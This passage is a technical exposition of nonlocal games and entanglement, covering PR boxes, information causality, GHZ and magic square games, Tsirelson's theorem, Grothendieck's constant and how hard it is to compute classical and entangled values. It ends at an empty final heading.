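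Suppose Alice has a string $x$ of $n$ bits, Bob has a string $y$ of the same length, and Bob wants to know $f(x,y)$, which is 0 or 1. They share one PR box for each of the $2^n$ strings $z$ that Bob might hold. Alice enters $f(x,z)$ into box $z$, and Bob enters 1 if $z = y$ and 0 otherwise. Their outputs from box $y$ differ exactly when $f(x,y) = 1$, and their outputs from every other box are equal. Alice adds her outputs modulo 2 and sends Bob the result, and he adds his own outputs to it modulo 2 to get $f(x,y)$. One bit of communication is therefore enough for any function and any $n$, although the number of boxes grows exponentially with $n$. With entanglement instead of PR boxes, some functions still require $n$ bits of communication.

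Imperfect boxes would have a similar effect. Brassard, Buhrman and colleagues showed in *A limit on nonlocality* (2006) that if players could win the CHSH game more than about 91% of the time, one bit of communication would let them compute every such function with a success probability that stays above one half by a fixed margin. *Is Communication Complexity Physical?* (2007) extends the argument to any number of parties.

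This leaves a gap between 85% and 91%. In *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity*, Shutty, Wootters and Hayden (2018) proved that a large class of proof strategies cannot lower the 91% figure. However, they also found another game in which any win probability above the entangled value would make communication complexity trivial. The principle cannot identify the entangled policies exactly because, according to *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography*, a slightly larger class, the "almost quantum" correlations, does not make communication complexity trivial either.

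Information causality, a principle from 2009, comes closer. Alice holds $N$ independent random bits, and Bob has to guess one of them, which Alice does not know in advance. If she sends him $m$ bits, the information his guesses would carry about each of the $N$ bits, added up, must not exceed $m$. Entangled policies obey this rule, but a PR box breaks it with two bits $x_0$ and $x_1$. Alice enters $x_0 \oplus x_1$, gets $a$ and sends $x_0 \oplus a$. Bob enters the number $y$ of the bit he wants, gets $b$ and adds it to the message:

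$$x_0 \oplus a \oplus b = x_0 \oplus \big((x_0 \oplus x_1) \wedge y\big) = x_y.$$

He can learn either bit with certainty, which makes two bits of information from a message of one.

To reach Tsirelson's bound, one has to nest this protocol, as *Quantum prepare-and-measure scenarios* (2026) describes. With four bits, Alice encodes each pair as above and then uses a third box to encode the two resulting messages as one. Bob decodes the message he needs and then the bit. With $2^k$ bits, he uses $k$ boxes, one at each level. Suppose each box wins the CHSH game with probability $(1+E)/2$ on every pair of questions. Two errors cancel, so Bob guesses correctly with probability $(1+E^k)/2$. The total information is then at least

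$$2^k \cdot \frac{E^{2k}}{2\ln 2} = \frac{(2E^2)^k}{2\ln2}.$$

If $E > 1/\sqrt2$, this amount of information grows without limit and eventually exceeds the single bit that Alice sent. The win probability at $E = 1/\sqrt2$ is 0.854, which is Tsirelson's bound, so the principle forbids any higher win probability.

Two results from autumn 2026 show how far this explanation extends. Gachechiladze and Miklin used a new communication protocol to derive the entire Tsirelson-Landau-Masanes criterion from an earlier generalisation of the principle to correlated bits. For two observations and two actions per agent, this criterion is exact whenever each agent takes both actions equally often on each observation. But Pompili and Weilenmann (2026) proved in *Information causality does not single out the set of quantum correlations* that the principle does not fully describe quantum policies once each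 agent has three observations. They constructed a policy that satisfies every known version of information causality, for any number of bits and copies, but that no entangled state can produce.

Their policy belongs to a family in which Alice could in theory have a double with the same statistical relation to Bob. No such policy beats shared randomness in the CHSH game, because the agents could imitate it by drawing Alice's answer to one question and her double's answer to the other in advance, then having Bob choose his answer to fit both. One double is not enough to do this with three questions, so there may be policies beyond entanglement that cannot be detected with the CHSH game.

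### A test for tasks where entanglement cannot help

The non-signalling class is useful even though agents cannot carry out all of its policies. Every entangled policy belongs to it, so for any task

$$\text{classical value} \le \text{entangled value} \le \text{non-signalling value}.$$

If the shared-randomness and non-signalling values are equal, entanglement gives no advantage. A linear programme gives the non-signalling value by maximising $J(\pi)$, which is linear in $\pi$, subject to the equations and inequalities that define non-signalling policies. For two agents with ten observations and two actions each, the programme has 400 variables, while there are more than a million deterministic policies.

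For some tasks, the best non-signalling policy can be worked out by hand. Suppose two agents each have two actions, and the actions affect the reward only through whether they match. A non-signalling policy can then do as well as someone who sees both observations. The first agent picks its action by flipping a fair coin, and the second agent's action matches or differs from the first's, whichever is better for that pair of observations.

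Deshpande and Kulkarni's estimation problem has this form. In the earlier example, each agent observes the hidden bit correctly with probability $\tfrac45$, and a correct estimate earns 1 or 3. Someone who saw both observations would estimate 0 only if both were 0, and would earn 1.76 on average. The classical value is 1.6, so the test does not rule out an advantage. The measurements given earlier achieve 1.615, so the entangled value lies between 1.615 and 1.76.

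Now let the first agent be right with probability $\tfrac{9}{10}$ and the second with probability $\tfrac35$. The best estimate given both observations is then the first agent's observation, which earns 1.8. The team can earn this without entanglement if the first agent plays what it observes and the second always plays 0. The classical and non-signalling values are both 1.8, so entanglement cannot help. This is an example of Deshpande and Kulkarni's finding that the advantage disappears once one agent is much better informed than the other.

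A non-signalling value above the classical value does not guarantee that entanglement helps. In Ding and Jiang's trading example, if each server sees the warning sign with probability 0.2, the classical value is 0.96 and the non-signalling value is 1, but entanglement does not help because 0.2 is below their threshold of 0.293. For three agents, *Bell nonlocality* reports a facet of the shared-randomness polytope whose Bell inequality can be violated by some non-signalling policies but by no entangled policy. Such cases require a tighter upper bound on the entangled value, which a hierarchy of semidefinite programmes can provide.

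## Games that entangled agents win every time

In the CHSH game, Tsirelson's bound means that entangled players lose at least about 15% of rounds. In some other games, entangled players can win every round, while players with only shared randomness will sometimes lose whatever their strategy. The entangled value of such a game is 1, so even unlimited communication could not improve on it.

### Three players: the GHZ game

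This game is named after Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger, who published the idea behind it in the late 1980s. A referee gives Alice, Bob and Charlie one bit each, $x$, $y$ and $z$, choosing with equal probability among the combinations 000, 110, 101 and 011. They answer with bits $a$, $b$ and $c$. In the form that Gardiner and colleagues use, they win if

$$a \oplus b \oplus c = x \vee y \vee z,$$

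where $\vee$ (OR) gives 1 if at least one of the bits is 1. The number of 1s among the answers must therefore be even on 000 and odd on the other three combinations.

A fixed rule consists of six bits, such as $a_0$ for Alice's answer to question 0. To win every time, it would have to satisfy

$$a_0 \oplus b_0 \oplus c_0 = 0, \quad a_1 \oplus b_1 \oplus c_0 = 1, \quad a_1 \oplus b_0 \oplus c_1 = 1, \quad a_0 \oplus b_1 \oplus c_1 = 1.$$

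Each of the six bits appears in exactly two equations, so the left sides add up to 0 modulo 2. The right sides add up to 1, so at least one equation must fail. If Alice always answers 1 and the others always answer 0, only the first one fails, so the classical value is $\tfrac34$.

The entangled players share three qubits in the GHZ state, $(|000\rangle + |111\rangle)/\sqrt2$. On question 0, a player measures in the diagonal basis. On question 1, the player measures in the basis $(|0\rangle \pm i|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$. The answer is 0 for the vector with the plus sign and 1 for the vector with the minus sign. Alice's answer $a$ to question $x$ thus corresponds to the vector

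$$\frac{|0\rangle + (-1)^a\, i^x\, |1\rangle}{\sqrt2},$$

and likewise for Bob and Charlie. For a pure state and single vectors like these, the Born rule gives the squared magnitude of an inner product. Only the $|000\rangle$ and $|111\rangle$ components contribute, so

$$\pi(a,b,c \mid x,y,z) = \tfrac{1}{16}\Big|\,1 + (-1)^{a+b+c}\,(-i)^{x+y+z}\,\Big|^2.$$

The factor $(-i)^{x+y+z}$ is 1 when the questions are 000 and $-1$ for the other combinations of questions, which all contain two 1s. For a winning combination of answers, the two terms add up to 2 and its probability is $\tfrac14$. For a losing one, the terms cancel and the probability is 0. Each combination of questions has four equally likely winning combinations of answers, so the players always win.

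*Quantum Pseudo-Telepathy* (Brassard, Broadbent and Tapp, 2005) also describes a version for $n$ players, in which an even number receive question 1. The players win if the number of 1s among their answers has the same parity as half the number of 1s among their questions. The same measurements on an $n$-qubit GHZ state always win. The classical value is $\tfrac12 + 2^{-\lceil n/2 \rceil}$, which is 75% for three players and about 53% for ten.

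### Two players: the magic square

Two players need more questions and answers than this to have a perfect strategy. In the Mermin-Peres magic square game, the referee picks a row and a column of a 3 × 3 grid, independently and uniformly at random. Alice learns only the row and Bob only the column. Alice fills her row with three numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, whose product must be $+1$. Bob fills his column in the same way, but his product must be $-1$. They win if their numbers match in the cell where the row and column cross.

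A fixed rule gives Alice a complete grid, from which she reads off whichever row she needs, and gives Bob another. The nine numbers in Alice's grid multiply to $(+1)^3 = 1$ and those in Bob's to $(-1)^3 = -1$. The grids therefore differ in at least one cell, and the players lose if the referee picks it. One cell is enough, as in this pair:

$$\text{Alice: } \begin{pmatrix} + & + & + \\ + & + & + \\ - & - & + \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{Bob: } \begin{pmatrix} + & + & + \\ + & + & + \\ - & - & - \end{pmatrix}.$$

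The classical value is therefore $\tfrac89$. *Experimental Demonstration of Quantum Pseudotelepathy* (Xu, Zhen and colleagues, 2022) lists nine such strategies, one for each losing cell. If the players choose among them with shared randomness, they win with probability $\tfrac89$ on every combination of row and column.

*Beating one bit of communication with and without quantum pseudo-telepathy* (2023) notes that Alice and Bob could also win every time without entanglement if Alice could send Bob one bit. With the grids above, she can use the bit to tell him whether she has the third row. If she does and he has the third column, he answers $-,+,+$ instead of $+,+,-$.

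### Nine measurements on two qubits

The entangled strategy fills the grid with measurements instead of numbers. As in the proof of Tsirelson's bound, one matrix can stand for a measurement with outcomes $+1$ and $-1$: the projection for $+1$ minus the projection for $-1$. The building blocks are the Pauli matrices,

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -i \\ i & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

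$Z$ is the measurement in the standard basis, $X$ is the measurement in the diagonal basis, and $Y$ is the measurement that GHZ players make on question 1. Each matrix squares to the identity, and swapping two different matrices in a product changes the product's sign, so $XZ = -ZX$. Anantharam uses the following table, in which the two factors act on a player's two qubits.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
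|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | $I \otimes Z$ | $Z \otimes I$ | $Z \otimes Z$ |
| Row 2 | $X \otimes I$ | $I \otimes X$ | $X \otimes X$ |
| Row 3 | $-X \otimes Z$ | $-Z \otimes X$ | $Y \otimes Y$ |

Within any row or column, the three matrices commute. For $X \otimes X$ and $Z \otimes Z$, for example, exchanging the order changes the sign once for each qubit, and the two changes cancel. A player can therefore make all three measurements on the same two qubits in any order, and the product of the outcomes is fixed by the product of the matrices. Every row multiplies to $I$, so Alice's numbers always multiply to $+1$. Every column multiplies to $-I$, so Bob's always multiply to $-1$. In the third column, for instance, $ZXY = iI$, and so

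$$(Z \otimes Z)(X \otimes X)(Y \otimes Y) = ZXY \otimes ZXY = iI \otimes iI = -I.$$

No grid of numbers can do this, because the product of nine numbers is the same whether we multiply them by rows or by columns. The order of multiplication can matter for matrices, and here the top left entry, $I \otimes Z$, does not commute with the central one, $I \otimes X$.

For the first two rows and the first two columns, it is enough to measure each qubit separately and multiply the results. The third column requires a joint measurement, which tells Bob which of the four Bell states his own two qubits are in. Each result gives him one of the four columns that the rules allow:

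| Bob's result | $Z \otimes Z$ | $X \otimes X$ | $Y \otimes Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(\lvert 00\rangle + \lvert 11\rangle)/\sqrt2$ | $+1$ | $+1$ | $-1$ |
| $(\lvert 00\rangle - \lvert 11\rangle)/\sqrt2$ | $+1$ | $-1$ | $+1$ |
| $(\lvert 01\rangle + \lvert 10\rangle)/\sqrt2$ | $-1$ | $+1$ | $+1$ |
| $(\lvert 01\rangle - \lvert 10\rangle)/\sqrt2$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |

### Why the common cell always agrees

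So far, the measurements guarantee only that each player obeys the rules. The agreement comes from the shared state, which consists of two Bell states, with one qubit of each in Alice's hands and the other in Bob's. The Born rule takes the same form as for the single Bell state in the CHSH game, except that the matrices are four by four and the factor is a quarter instead of a half:

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho\,(M \otimes N)\big) = \tfrac14 \sum_{j,k} M_{jk} N_{jk}.$$

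In the common cell, both players measure the same matrix $M$ from the table. All nine matrices are real and symmetric, including $Y \otimes Y$, in which the imaginary entries multiply to real ones. The expected product of the two outcomes is therefore

$$\tfrac14 \sum_{j,k} M_{jk}^2 = \tfrac14\, \mathrm{tr}(M^2) = \tfrac14\, \mathrm{tr}(I) = 1.$$

A product that is always $+1$ or $-1$ can average 1 only if it is always $+1$, so the two numbers always match. The players' other measurements do not interfere, because they commute with $M$. (In *Device-Independent Conference Keys from Parity-Extended Games* (2026), Bob measures the complex conjugates of the matrices. With this table that changes nothing, since they are real.)

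Anantharam uses the game as one stage of a long-run control problem, with the product of the two numbers as the reward. The best expected reward in a single round is then $\tfrac79$ with shared randomness and 1 with entanglement.

### The smallest perfect game for two players

The first two-player games that entangled players can win every time had hundreds of questions. In *Nature's simplest perfect strategy*, Zambrini Cruzeiro and Cabello (2026) proved that the smallest such game is the magic square, with three questions and four possible answers per player, when games are compared first by their number of questions.

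Earlier work had shown that in a game that only entangled players can win every time, each player must have at least three questions. The new theorem covers games in which one player has three questions and at most three answers to each, however many questions and answers the other player has. For any entangled policy in these games, there is a fixed rule that, on every pair of questions, gives answers that the entangled policy also gives with positive probability. If the entangled policy never loses, those answers all win, so the fixed rule never loses either. If each player has three questions, then both need at least four answers to some question for the game to be one that only entangled players can win every time.

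The advantage does not always hold with more players. *The Mermin-Peres Magic Square Game With Three or More Players* (2026) replaces the square with a cube or a higher-dimensional grid. The classical value stays at $\tfrac89$, but the corresponding entangled strategy need not beat it, because a player cannot be maximally entangled with several others at once.

### What a perfect score proves

In the best entangled strategy for the CHSH game, every combination of answers sometimes occurs, and only the frequencies are impossible with shared randomness. In the GHZ and magic square games, entangled agents never give losing answers, which is impossible with shared randomness whatever the frequencies of the other answers. A parity argument proves, without an inequality, that any fixed rule for answering must sometimes lose.

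Shared randomness also can't account for even a fraction of the rounds in a perfect policy. Players could reproduce the best entangled CHSH policy by using shared randomness in about 59% of rounds and a PR box in the rest. They couldn't reproduce a perfect policy this way, because shared randomness only chooses among fixed rules, and every fixed rule loses on some question. *All pure entangled states can lead to fully nonlocal correlations* (Renner, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) calls such policies fully nonlocal and gives the magic square as an example.

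A single lost round refutes a claim to have a perfect strategy, but no number of wins proves one. Brassard and colleagues criticise the common statement that one round can rule out a classical explanation, because classical players may simply be lucky. If the referee asks fresh random questions in each round, the chance that classical players win every round falls below one in a million after 49 rounds of the GHZ game or 118 of the magic square. (Receiving the questions for many rounds at once can improve their chances.)

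Real devices lose some rounds. Xu and colleagues played the magic square with pairs of photons, each pair carrying one Bell state in its polarisation and another in its orbital angular momentum. They won 93.84% of about 1.08 million rounds, and more than 91% for every combination of row and column. The result assumes that the detected photons were representative and that the two sides did not communicate.

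Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2025), in *Quantum-Classical Separation in Bounded-Resource Tasks Arising from Measurement Contextuality*, report a win rate of 98.30% on a superconducting processor. Both players' qubits were on the same chip, so this measures the device's quality and does not test separated agents. The team also played the GHZ game with up to 71 players and always beat the classical value, though the margin shrank as the number of players grew.

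Once a device loses some rounds, the evidence is statistical, as it is for CHSH, so the players have to win significantly more often than the classical value. In the GHZ game, if the state is perfect and each of the three answers is wrong independently with the same probability, a formula from Brassard and colleagues implies that the players keep their advantage as long as that probability is below about 10%.

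### Pseudo-telepathy

Brassard and colleagues say that a game exhibits pseudo-telepathy if entangled players can win it with certainty and classical players cannot. The name comes from how the game would look to someone who knew only classical physics. *Can quantum mechanics help distributed computing?* (2008) gives an example in which Alice and Bob claim to be telepathic and to fill in a different magic square each time. An observer sees only one row and one column, which always agree where they cross. Since no complete square exists, the observer may conclude that the players are communicating.

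*Pseudo-telepathy* (Gisin, Méthot and Scarani, 2007) explains that the players make only the measurements they are asked for, and that the results do not come from a complete square of predetermined values.

The players do not exchange any information. Whatever column Bob has, Alice's measurement gives each of the four permitted versions of her row with probability $\tfrac14$, so she cannot learn his column from her answer. In the GHZ game, all four combinations of any two players' answers are equally likely, whatever the third player's question is.

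Real telepathy would let agents win every time at some games where entanglement cannot. In another game that Brassard and colleagues describe, Alice and Bob each hear the name of an animal and must both say whether the two names are the same. To win every time, Alice would have to change her answer when Bob's animal changed, so her answer would carry information about what he had heard. Entangled policies cannot do this because they are all non-signalling.

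## How large the advantage can be, and whether it can be computed

How large the advantage looks in the CHSH game depends on the measure. The entangled value is about 0.854 and the classical value is 0.75, so the win probabilities differ by $(\sqrt2-1)/4$, or about 0.104, and their ratio is about 1.14. Another common measure compares biases, where the bias is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. The biases are about 0.707 and 0.5, so their ratio is $\sqrt2$.

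| Game | Difference in win probability | Ratio of values | Ratio of biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHSH | 0.104 | 1.14 | 1.41 |
| Magic square | 0.111 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| GHZ (three players) | 0.250 | 1.33 | 2 |

The magic square has a larger advantage than CHSH when measured by the difference, but a smaller one by both ratios. *Operational criteria for quantum advantage in latency-constrained nonlocal games* (Li, Kikura and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference in expected reward, which is what a team gains per round. The difference depends on the unit of reward. A ratio does not, but adding the same amount to every reward changes it. The ratio of biases suits games in which random answers win half the time, because it counts only what the players achieve beyond guessing.

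### Entangled strategies as vectors

In a two-player XOR game, each player answers with one bit, and only $a \oplus b$ matters. CHSH is an example. If $f(x,y)$ is the correct value of $a \oplus b$ and $\mu(x,y)$ is the probability of the questions, the bias is

$$\sum_{x,y} M_{xy}\, E_{xy}, \qquad M_{xy} = \mu(x,y)\,(-1)^{f(x,y)},$$

where $E_{xy}$ is again the probability that the answers agree minus the probability that they differ. A fixed rule gives each question a sign, $\alpha_x$ or $\beta_y$, equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and then $E_{xy} = \alpha_x\beta_y$. Tsirelson proved that entanglement replaces the signs with vectors: entangled players can produce the correlations $E_{xy}$ exactly when there are real vectors of length 1 with $E_{xy} = u_x \cdot v_y$.

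To get vectors from a strategy, we write the measurements as matrices $A_x$ and $B_y$ whose squares are the identity, as in the proof of Tsirelson's bound. We can assume the shared state is described by a single vector $\psi$, because giving Alice a suitable extra system always makes this possible. Then $(A_x \otimes I)\psi$ and $(I \otimes B_y)\psi$ have length 1, and their inner product is $E_{xy}$. These vectors may be complex, but listing their real and imaginary parts separately gives real vectors with the same inner products.

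For the converse, let the vectors have $d$ coordinates. Take matrices $C_1, \dots, C_d$ that each square to the identity and change the sign of a product when two of them swap places. The Pauli matrices $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ serve for $d = 3$, and tensor products of them serve for larger $d$. Alice measures

$$A_x = \sum_k u_{x,k}\, C_k,$$

and Bob measures the transpose of the same sum with $v_y$ in place of $u_x$. In $A_x^2$ the cross terms cancel, which leaves the identity, so this is a valid measurement. If the players share the maximally entangled state $\sum_j |jj\rangle/\sqrt D$, the correlation is $u_x \cdot v_y$, because $\mathrm{tr}(C_kC_l)$ is $D$ for $k = l$ and 0 otherwise. The dimension $D$ is $2^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$. *Quantum XOR Games* (2012) notes that this kind of state is always enough for the best bias.

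For CHSH, two dimensions are enough. Alice's vectors lie at 0° and 90° and Bob's at 45° and −45°. These angles are twice the measurement angles used earlier. Each of the four terms contributes $\tfrac14\cos 45°$, for a total of 0.707.

Finding the best vectors is a semidefinite programme. It maximises a linear function of the matrix of the vectors' inner products, which must be positive semidefinite and have 1s on its diagonal. Standard software solves such programmes to any fixed accuracy in time polynomial in the number of questions.

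### Grothendieck's constant

The real Grothendieck constant $K_G$ is the smallest number such that, for every matrix $M$, the best total with unit vectors is at most $K_G$ times the best total with signs. Alexander Grothendieck introduced it in the 1950s for reasons unrelated to physics. Jones and Malavolta (2026) explain in *The Grothendieck Constant is Strictly Larger than Davie–Reeds' Bound* that, by Tsirelson's theorem, $K_G$ is also the largest ratio of quantum to classical bias in two-player XOR games.

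Why is there a ceiling at all? Players with only shared randomness can imitate the vectors. They draw a random direction in advance, and each answers according to which side of the perpendicular plane their own vector falls on. A plane separates two vectors at an angle $\theta$ with probability $\theta/\pi$, so the correlation is

$$1 - \frac{2\theta}{\pi} = \frac2\pi \arcsin(u_x\cdot v_y).$$

Jean-Louis Krivine removed the arcsine by replacing the vectors with new ones whose inner products are $\sin(c\, u_x\cdot v_y)$, where $c = \ln(1+\sqrt2)$. Such vectors exist because every power of $u_x \cdot v_y$ is itself an inner product of tensor powers, and because the absolute values of the coefficients in the power series for $\sin(ct)$ sum to $\sinh c = 1$. The players then achieve $2c/\pi \approx 0.561$ times the entangled correlation on every pair of questions, in any game. The ratio of biases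 is therefore at most $1/0.561 \approx 1.782$.

Krivine conjectured that his bound was exact, and Braverman and colleagues disproved this in 2011. The best lower bound, 1.6769, hardly moved from the 1980s until 2026. In August, Saha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant*, raised it to $6\pi/11 \approx 1.714$ in a collaboration between people and an AI research system. In October, Heilman, Jones and Malavolta (2026), in *Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant*, proved

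$$1.773 \le K_G \le 1.7799,$$

and their numerical search suggests a value of about 1.779. Peng (2026), in *Certified Fourier rounding for the real Grothendieck inequality*, gives the slightly lower upper bound 1.77987164.

The games behind the older lower bound illustrate what makes a task hard without entanglement. In one game that Jones and Malavolta describe, each player receives a random vector with many coordinates, and their answers must match if the two vectors have a positive inner product and differ if it is negative. The ratio of biases for this game is $\pi/2 \approx 1.571$. In another game, which is trivial on its own, both players receive the same vector and must give different answers. Mixing the two games in the right proportion raises the ratio to 1.6769, because players cannot tell which game they are playing, and similar vectors now sometimes require different answers.

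Small games do not come close to these ratios. Vectors in a plane cannot give a ratio above $\sqrt2$, which CHSH already reaches. Players can realise vectors in three dimensions with a single Bell state. For these vectors, *Exact classical bounds of bipartite correlation Bell inequalities using improved branch-and-bound* (Márton, Diviánszky and colleagues, 2026) raised the best known ratio to 1.4387, and the published upper bound is 1.4546. A construction by Fishburn and Reeds with 20 questions per player reaches $10/7 \approx 1.429$. If all pairs of questions must be equally likely, Márton and colleagues' examples above $\sqrt2$ have between 100 and 130 questions per player.

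### CHSH is nearly the best XOR game in win probability

No two-player XOR game gives entanglement a much larger gain in win probability than CHSH does. For questions $x$ and $y$, let $\theta$ be the angle between $u_x$ and $v_y$ when equal answers win, and between $u_x$ and $-v_y$ when different answers win. Entangled players win with probability $\cos^2(\theta/2)$, and players who use the random plane win with probability $p = 1 - \theta/\pi$. The entangled probability is therefore $\sin^2(\pi p/2)$, which exceeds $p$ by at most 0.1053. Averaging over the questions shows that entanglement adds at most 10.5 percentage points in any two-player XOR game, compared with 10.4 in CHSH.

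The same comparison, which Cleve and colleagues use for games with good classical strategies, shows that the ratio of values is at most 1.1382. CHSH reaches 1.1381. A ratio of biases near $K_G$ is possible only when both biases are fairly small. If the ratio is 1.77, the 10.5-point limit implies that entangled players win at most about 74% of the time. If entangled players win an XOR game every time, then $p = 1$ on every pair of questions, so they can also win every time without entanglement. *Non-local Boxes* (2025) states this result for all games in which two players answer with one bit each.

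### Gaps that grow without limit

No such ceiling exists once the players can choose among more answers. Khot and Vishnoi devised a suitable game for a problem in approximation algorithms, and Buhrman, Regev and colleagues analysed it as a nonlocal game in *Near-Optimal and Explicit Bell Inequality Violations* (2010). For $N$ a power of 2, the Hadamard code is a set of $N$ strings of $N$ bits. Any two of them differ in exactly half their positions, and their bitwise sum ($\oplus$) is also in the set. Two $N$-bit strings belong to the same group if their sum is in the code, which divides all $2^N$ strings into groups of $N$. The referee draws a uniformly random string $s$ and a noise string $z$, whose bits are each 1 with a probability $\eta$ slightly below one half. Alice learns the group of $s$, and Bob learns the group of $s \oplus z$. Each must name a string from their own group, and they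 win if the two strings sum to $z$.

In the entangled strategy, the players share the maximally entangled state of dimension $N$. A string $a$ corresponds to the vector with entries $(-1)^{a_i}/\sqrt N$. The vectors for one group are orthogonal, so they define a measurement with $N$ outcomes. The Born rule gives the answers $a$ and $b$ the probability

$$\frac1N\left(1 - \frac{2k}{N}\right)^2,$$

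where $k$ is the number of 1s in $a \oplus b$. There are $N$ pairs of answers that add up to $z$, so the players win with probability $(1-2k/N)^2$, where $k$ now counts the 1s in $z$. On average this is at least $(1-2\eta)^2$. With $\eta = \tfrac12 - 1/\ln N$, it equals $4/(\ln N)^2$. Without entanglement, the win probability is at most $N^{-\eta/(1-\eta)}$, which is of order $1/N$.

For $N = 1024$, the entangled players win at least 8.3% of the time, and players with only shared randomness win at most 2.2%. The ratio is almost 4, but the entangled team still loses most rounds with this strategy, and the game has more than $10^{305}$ possible questions per player.

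The Hidden Matching game, from the same paper, keeps the entangled value at 1. Alice receives a string $x$ of $N$ bits, and Bob receives a list that sorts the $N$ positions into pairs. Alice answers with a string $a$ of $\log_2 N$ bits. Bob names one pair $(i,j)$ from his list and a bit $d$. They win if

$$\big(a\cdot(i\oplus j)\big) \oplus d = x_i \oplus x_j,$$

where $i$ and $j$ are written in binary and the dot product is taken modulo 2. If players without entanglement did well, Alice could send $a$ to Bob, who could then work out $x_i \oplus x_j$. But a message of $\log_2 N$ bits is too short for this, and the paper concludes that such players beat one half by at most an amount of order $\log N/\sqrt N$.

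Adding a third player also removes the upper limit on the ratio of biases, even if everyone still answers with one bit. In the GHZ game the ratio is 2, which already exceeds $K_G$. Pérez-García and colleagues proved in 2008 that the ratio is unbounded for three-player XOR games, but their proof does not construct the games and gives little control over the number of questions. *Explicit lower and upper bounds on the entangled value of multiplayer XOR games* (2011) improves on this with random games that have $N^2$ questions per player and a ratio of order $\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors. If the third player's system has dimension $d$, the ratio cannot grow faster than $\sqrt d$. The proof of this bound replaces that player's measurements with a classical strategy, with a loss that depends on $d$, and applies Grothendieck's inequality to the other two players.

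These very large ratios occur only in games that the entangled players sometimes lose. According to *3XOR Games with Perfect Commuting Operator Strategies Have Perfect Tensor Product Strategies* (2020), if entangled players can win a three-player XOR game every time, they can do so with a GHZ state. With a GHZ state, the ratio of entangled to classical bias is at most $4K_G$, so classical players can win such a game with probability at least 0.57.

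Entanglement can make the difference between certain success and almost certain failure if the players receive the questions for $n$ magic squares at once and have to win all of them. Entangled players still win every time, using a fresh pair of Bell states for each square. The classical value falls exponentially towards 0, by the parallel repetition theorem that Ran Raz proved in the 1990s for every two-player game with a classical value below 1. It is at least $(8/9)^n$ and may be higher, because an answer for one square can depend on the questions for the others. The ratio of the entangled value to the classical value is therefore at most $(9/8)^n$. For a ratio of 2, the players need at least six squares, which means that each player has 729 possible questions, 4,096 possible answers and a system of dimension 4,096.

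| Task | Questions per player | Answers per player | Dimension per player | Growth of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khot-Vishnoi | $2^N/N$ | $N$ | $N$ | Values: $N/\log^2 N$ |
| Hidden Matching | Up to $2^N$ | $N$ | $N$ | Biases: $\sqrt N/\log N$ |
| Random three-player XOR | $N^2$ | 2 | $N$ | Biases: about $\sqrt N$ |
| $n$ magic squares | $3^n$ | $4^n$ | $4^n$ | Values: exponential in $n$, at most $(9/8)^n$ |

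The ratio in the Khot-Vishnoi game is close to the largest possible for its number of answers and its dimension, since the ratio cannot grow faster than $N$ with either $N$ answers or dimension $N$. The limit set by the number of questions is less well understood. *Random constructions in Bell inequalities* (2015) reports that for $N$ questions, the best lower and upper bounds on the largest ratio still differ by a factor of order $\sqrt N$.

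### Searching for the classical value

The classical value is the best score among a finite list of deterministic policies, but finding it is NP-hard even for two-player XOR games, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. For these games, the entangled value is therefore easier to compute than the classical one. The entangled bias approximates the classical bias to within a factor of $K_G$. The *Survey on Nonlocal Games and Operator Space Theory* (2015) notes that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor under the Unique Games conjecture, an unproven but widely used assumption in complexity theory.

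One can try every choice of signs for Alice's questions and work out Bob's best reply to each, which leaves $2^{n-1}$ cases for $n$ questions. An earlier exhaustive search took about a week for 42 questions per player. Márton and colleagues solved a game with 130 questions per player by fixing Alice's signs one at a time. After each choice, their program adds the best score from the questions settled so far to an upper bound on what the rest could add. If the sum does not exceed the best score already found, the program skips every way of completing that partial strategy. On random games, the running time still grew by a factor of about 1.45 with each extra question.

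### Bounds on the entangled value

Outside XOR games, there is no general formula for the entangled value, so researchers look for lower and upper bounds. Any explicit state and measurements give a lower bound. To find good ones, researchers can fix a dimension, hold the state and Bob's measurements constant, and use a semidefinite programme to find Alice's best measurements. They then do the same for Bob's measurements and for the state, and repeat the cycle until the reward stops rising. The resulting strategy may be only locally optimal.

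In 2007, Navascués, Pironio and Acín introduced a hierarchy of semidefinite programmes for computing upper bounds. Every entangled strategy gives a table of inner products among the state vector $\psi$ and all the vectors obtained by applying one projection $M(a \mid x)$ or $N(b \mid y)$ to it. This table is positive semidefinite, and some of its entries are the probabilities $\pi(a,b \mid x,y)$. Others must be 0 or equal to each other, because the projections for one question are orthogonal and Alice's matrices commute with Bob's.

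The programme maximises the expected reward over all tables with these properties. Some of these tables may not come from any real strategy, so the result can be too high but never too low. The next level adds products of two projections, the one after that products of three, and so on. Each level gives a bound at least as tight as the last but requires a much larger table. For two-player XOR games, the first level gives the exact maximum.

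The lower bounds from explicit strategies and the upper bounds from the hierarchy often agree. One example is the additional Bell inequality that appears when each agent has three observations and two actions. Shared randomness can reach at most 0, a Bell state reaches 0.25, and larger entangled systems reach about 0.250875384514, which matches the hierarchy's upper bound to roughly twelve decimal places. Pál and Vértesi found the strategies for these larger systems and conjectured that no finite system attains the maximum.

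### Tasks with no best entangled policy

In 2017, William Slofstra constructed a game that players sharing entanglement can win with probability as close to 1 as they like, but cannot win every time with any shared state and local measurements, even in infinite dimensions. Like the magic square, it is based on a system of equations modulo 2 that no fixed assignment of bits can satisfy. One player receives an equation and the other a variable from it, and their answers must satisfy the equation and agree on the variable.

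The set of entangled policies is therefore not closed, so a sequence of them can approach a policy outside the set. In Slofstra's game, a team can improve on any strategy by using larger systems, but it never reaches the value of 1. This cannot happen with shared randomness, because some deterministic policy is always optimal. Dykema, Paulsen and Prakash later showed that the set of entangled policies is not closed even with five observations and two actions per agent.

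### No algorithm works for every game

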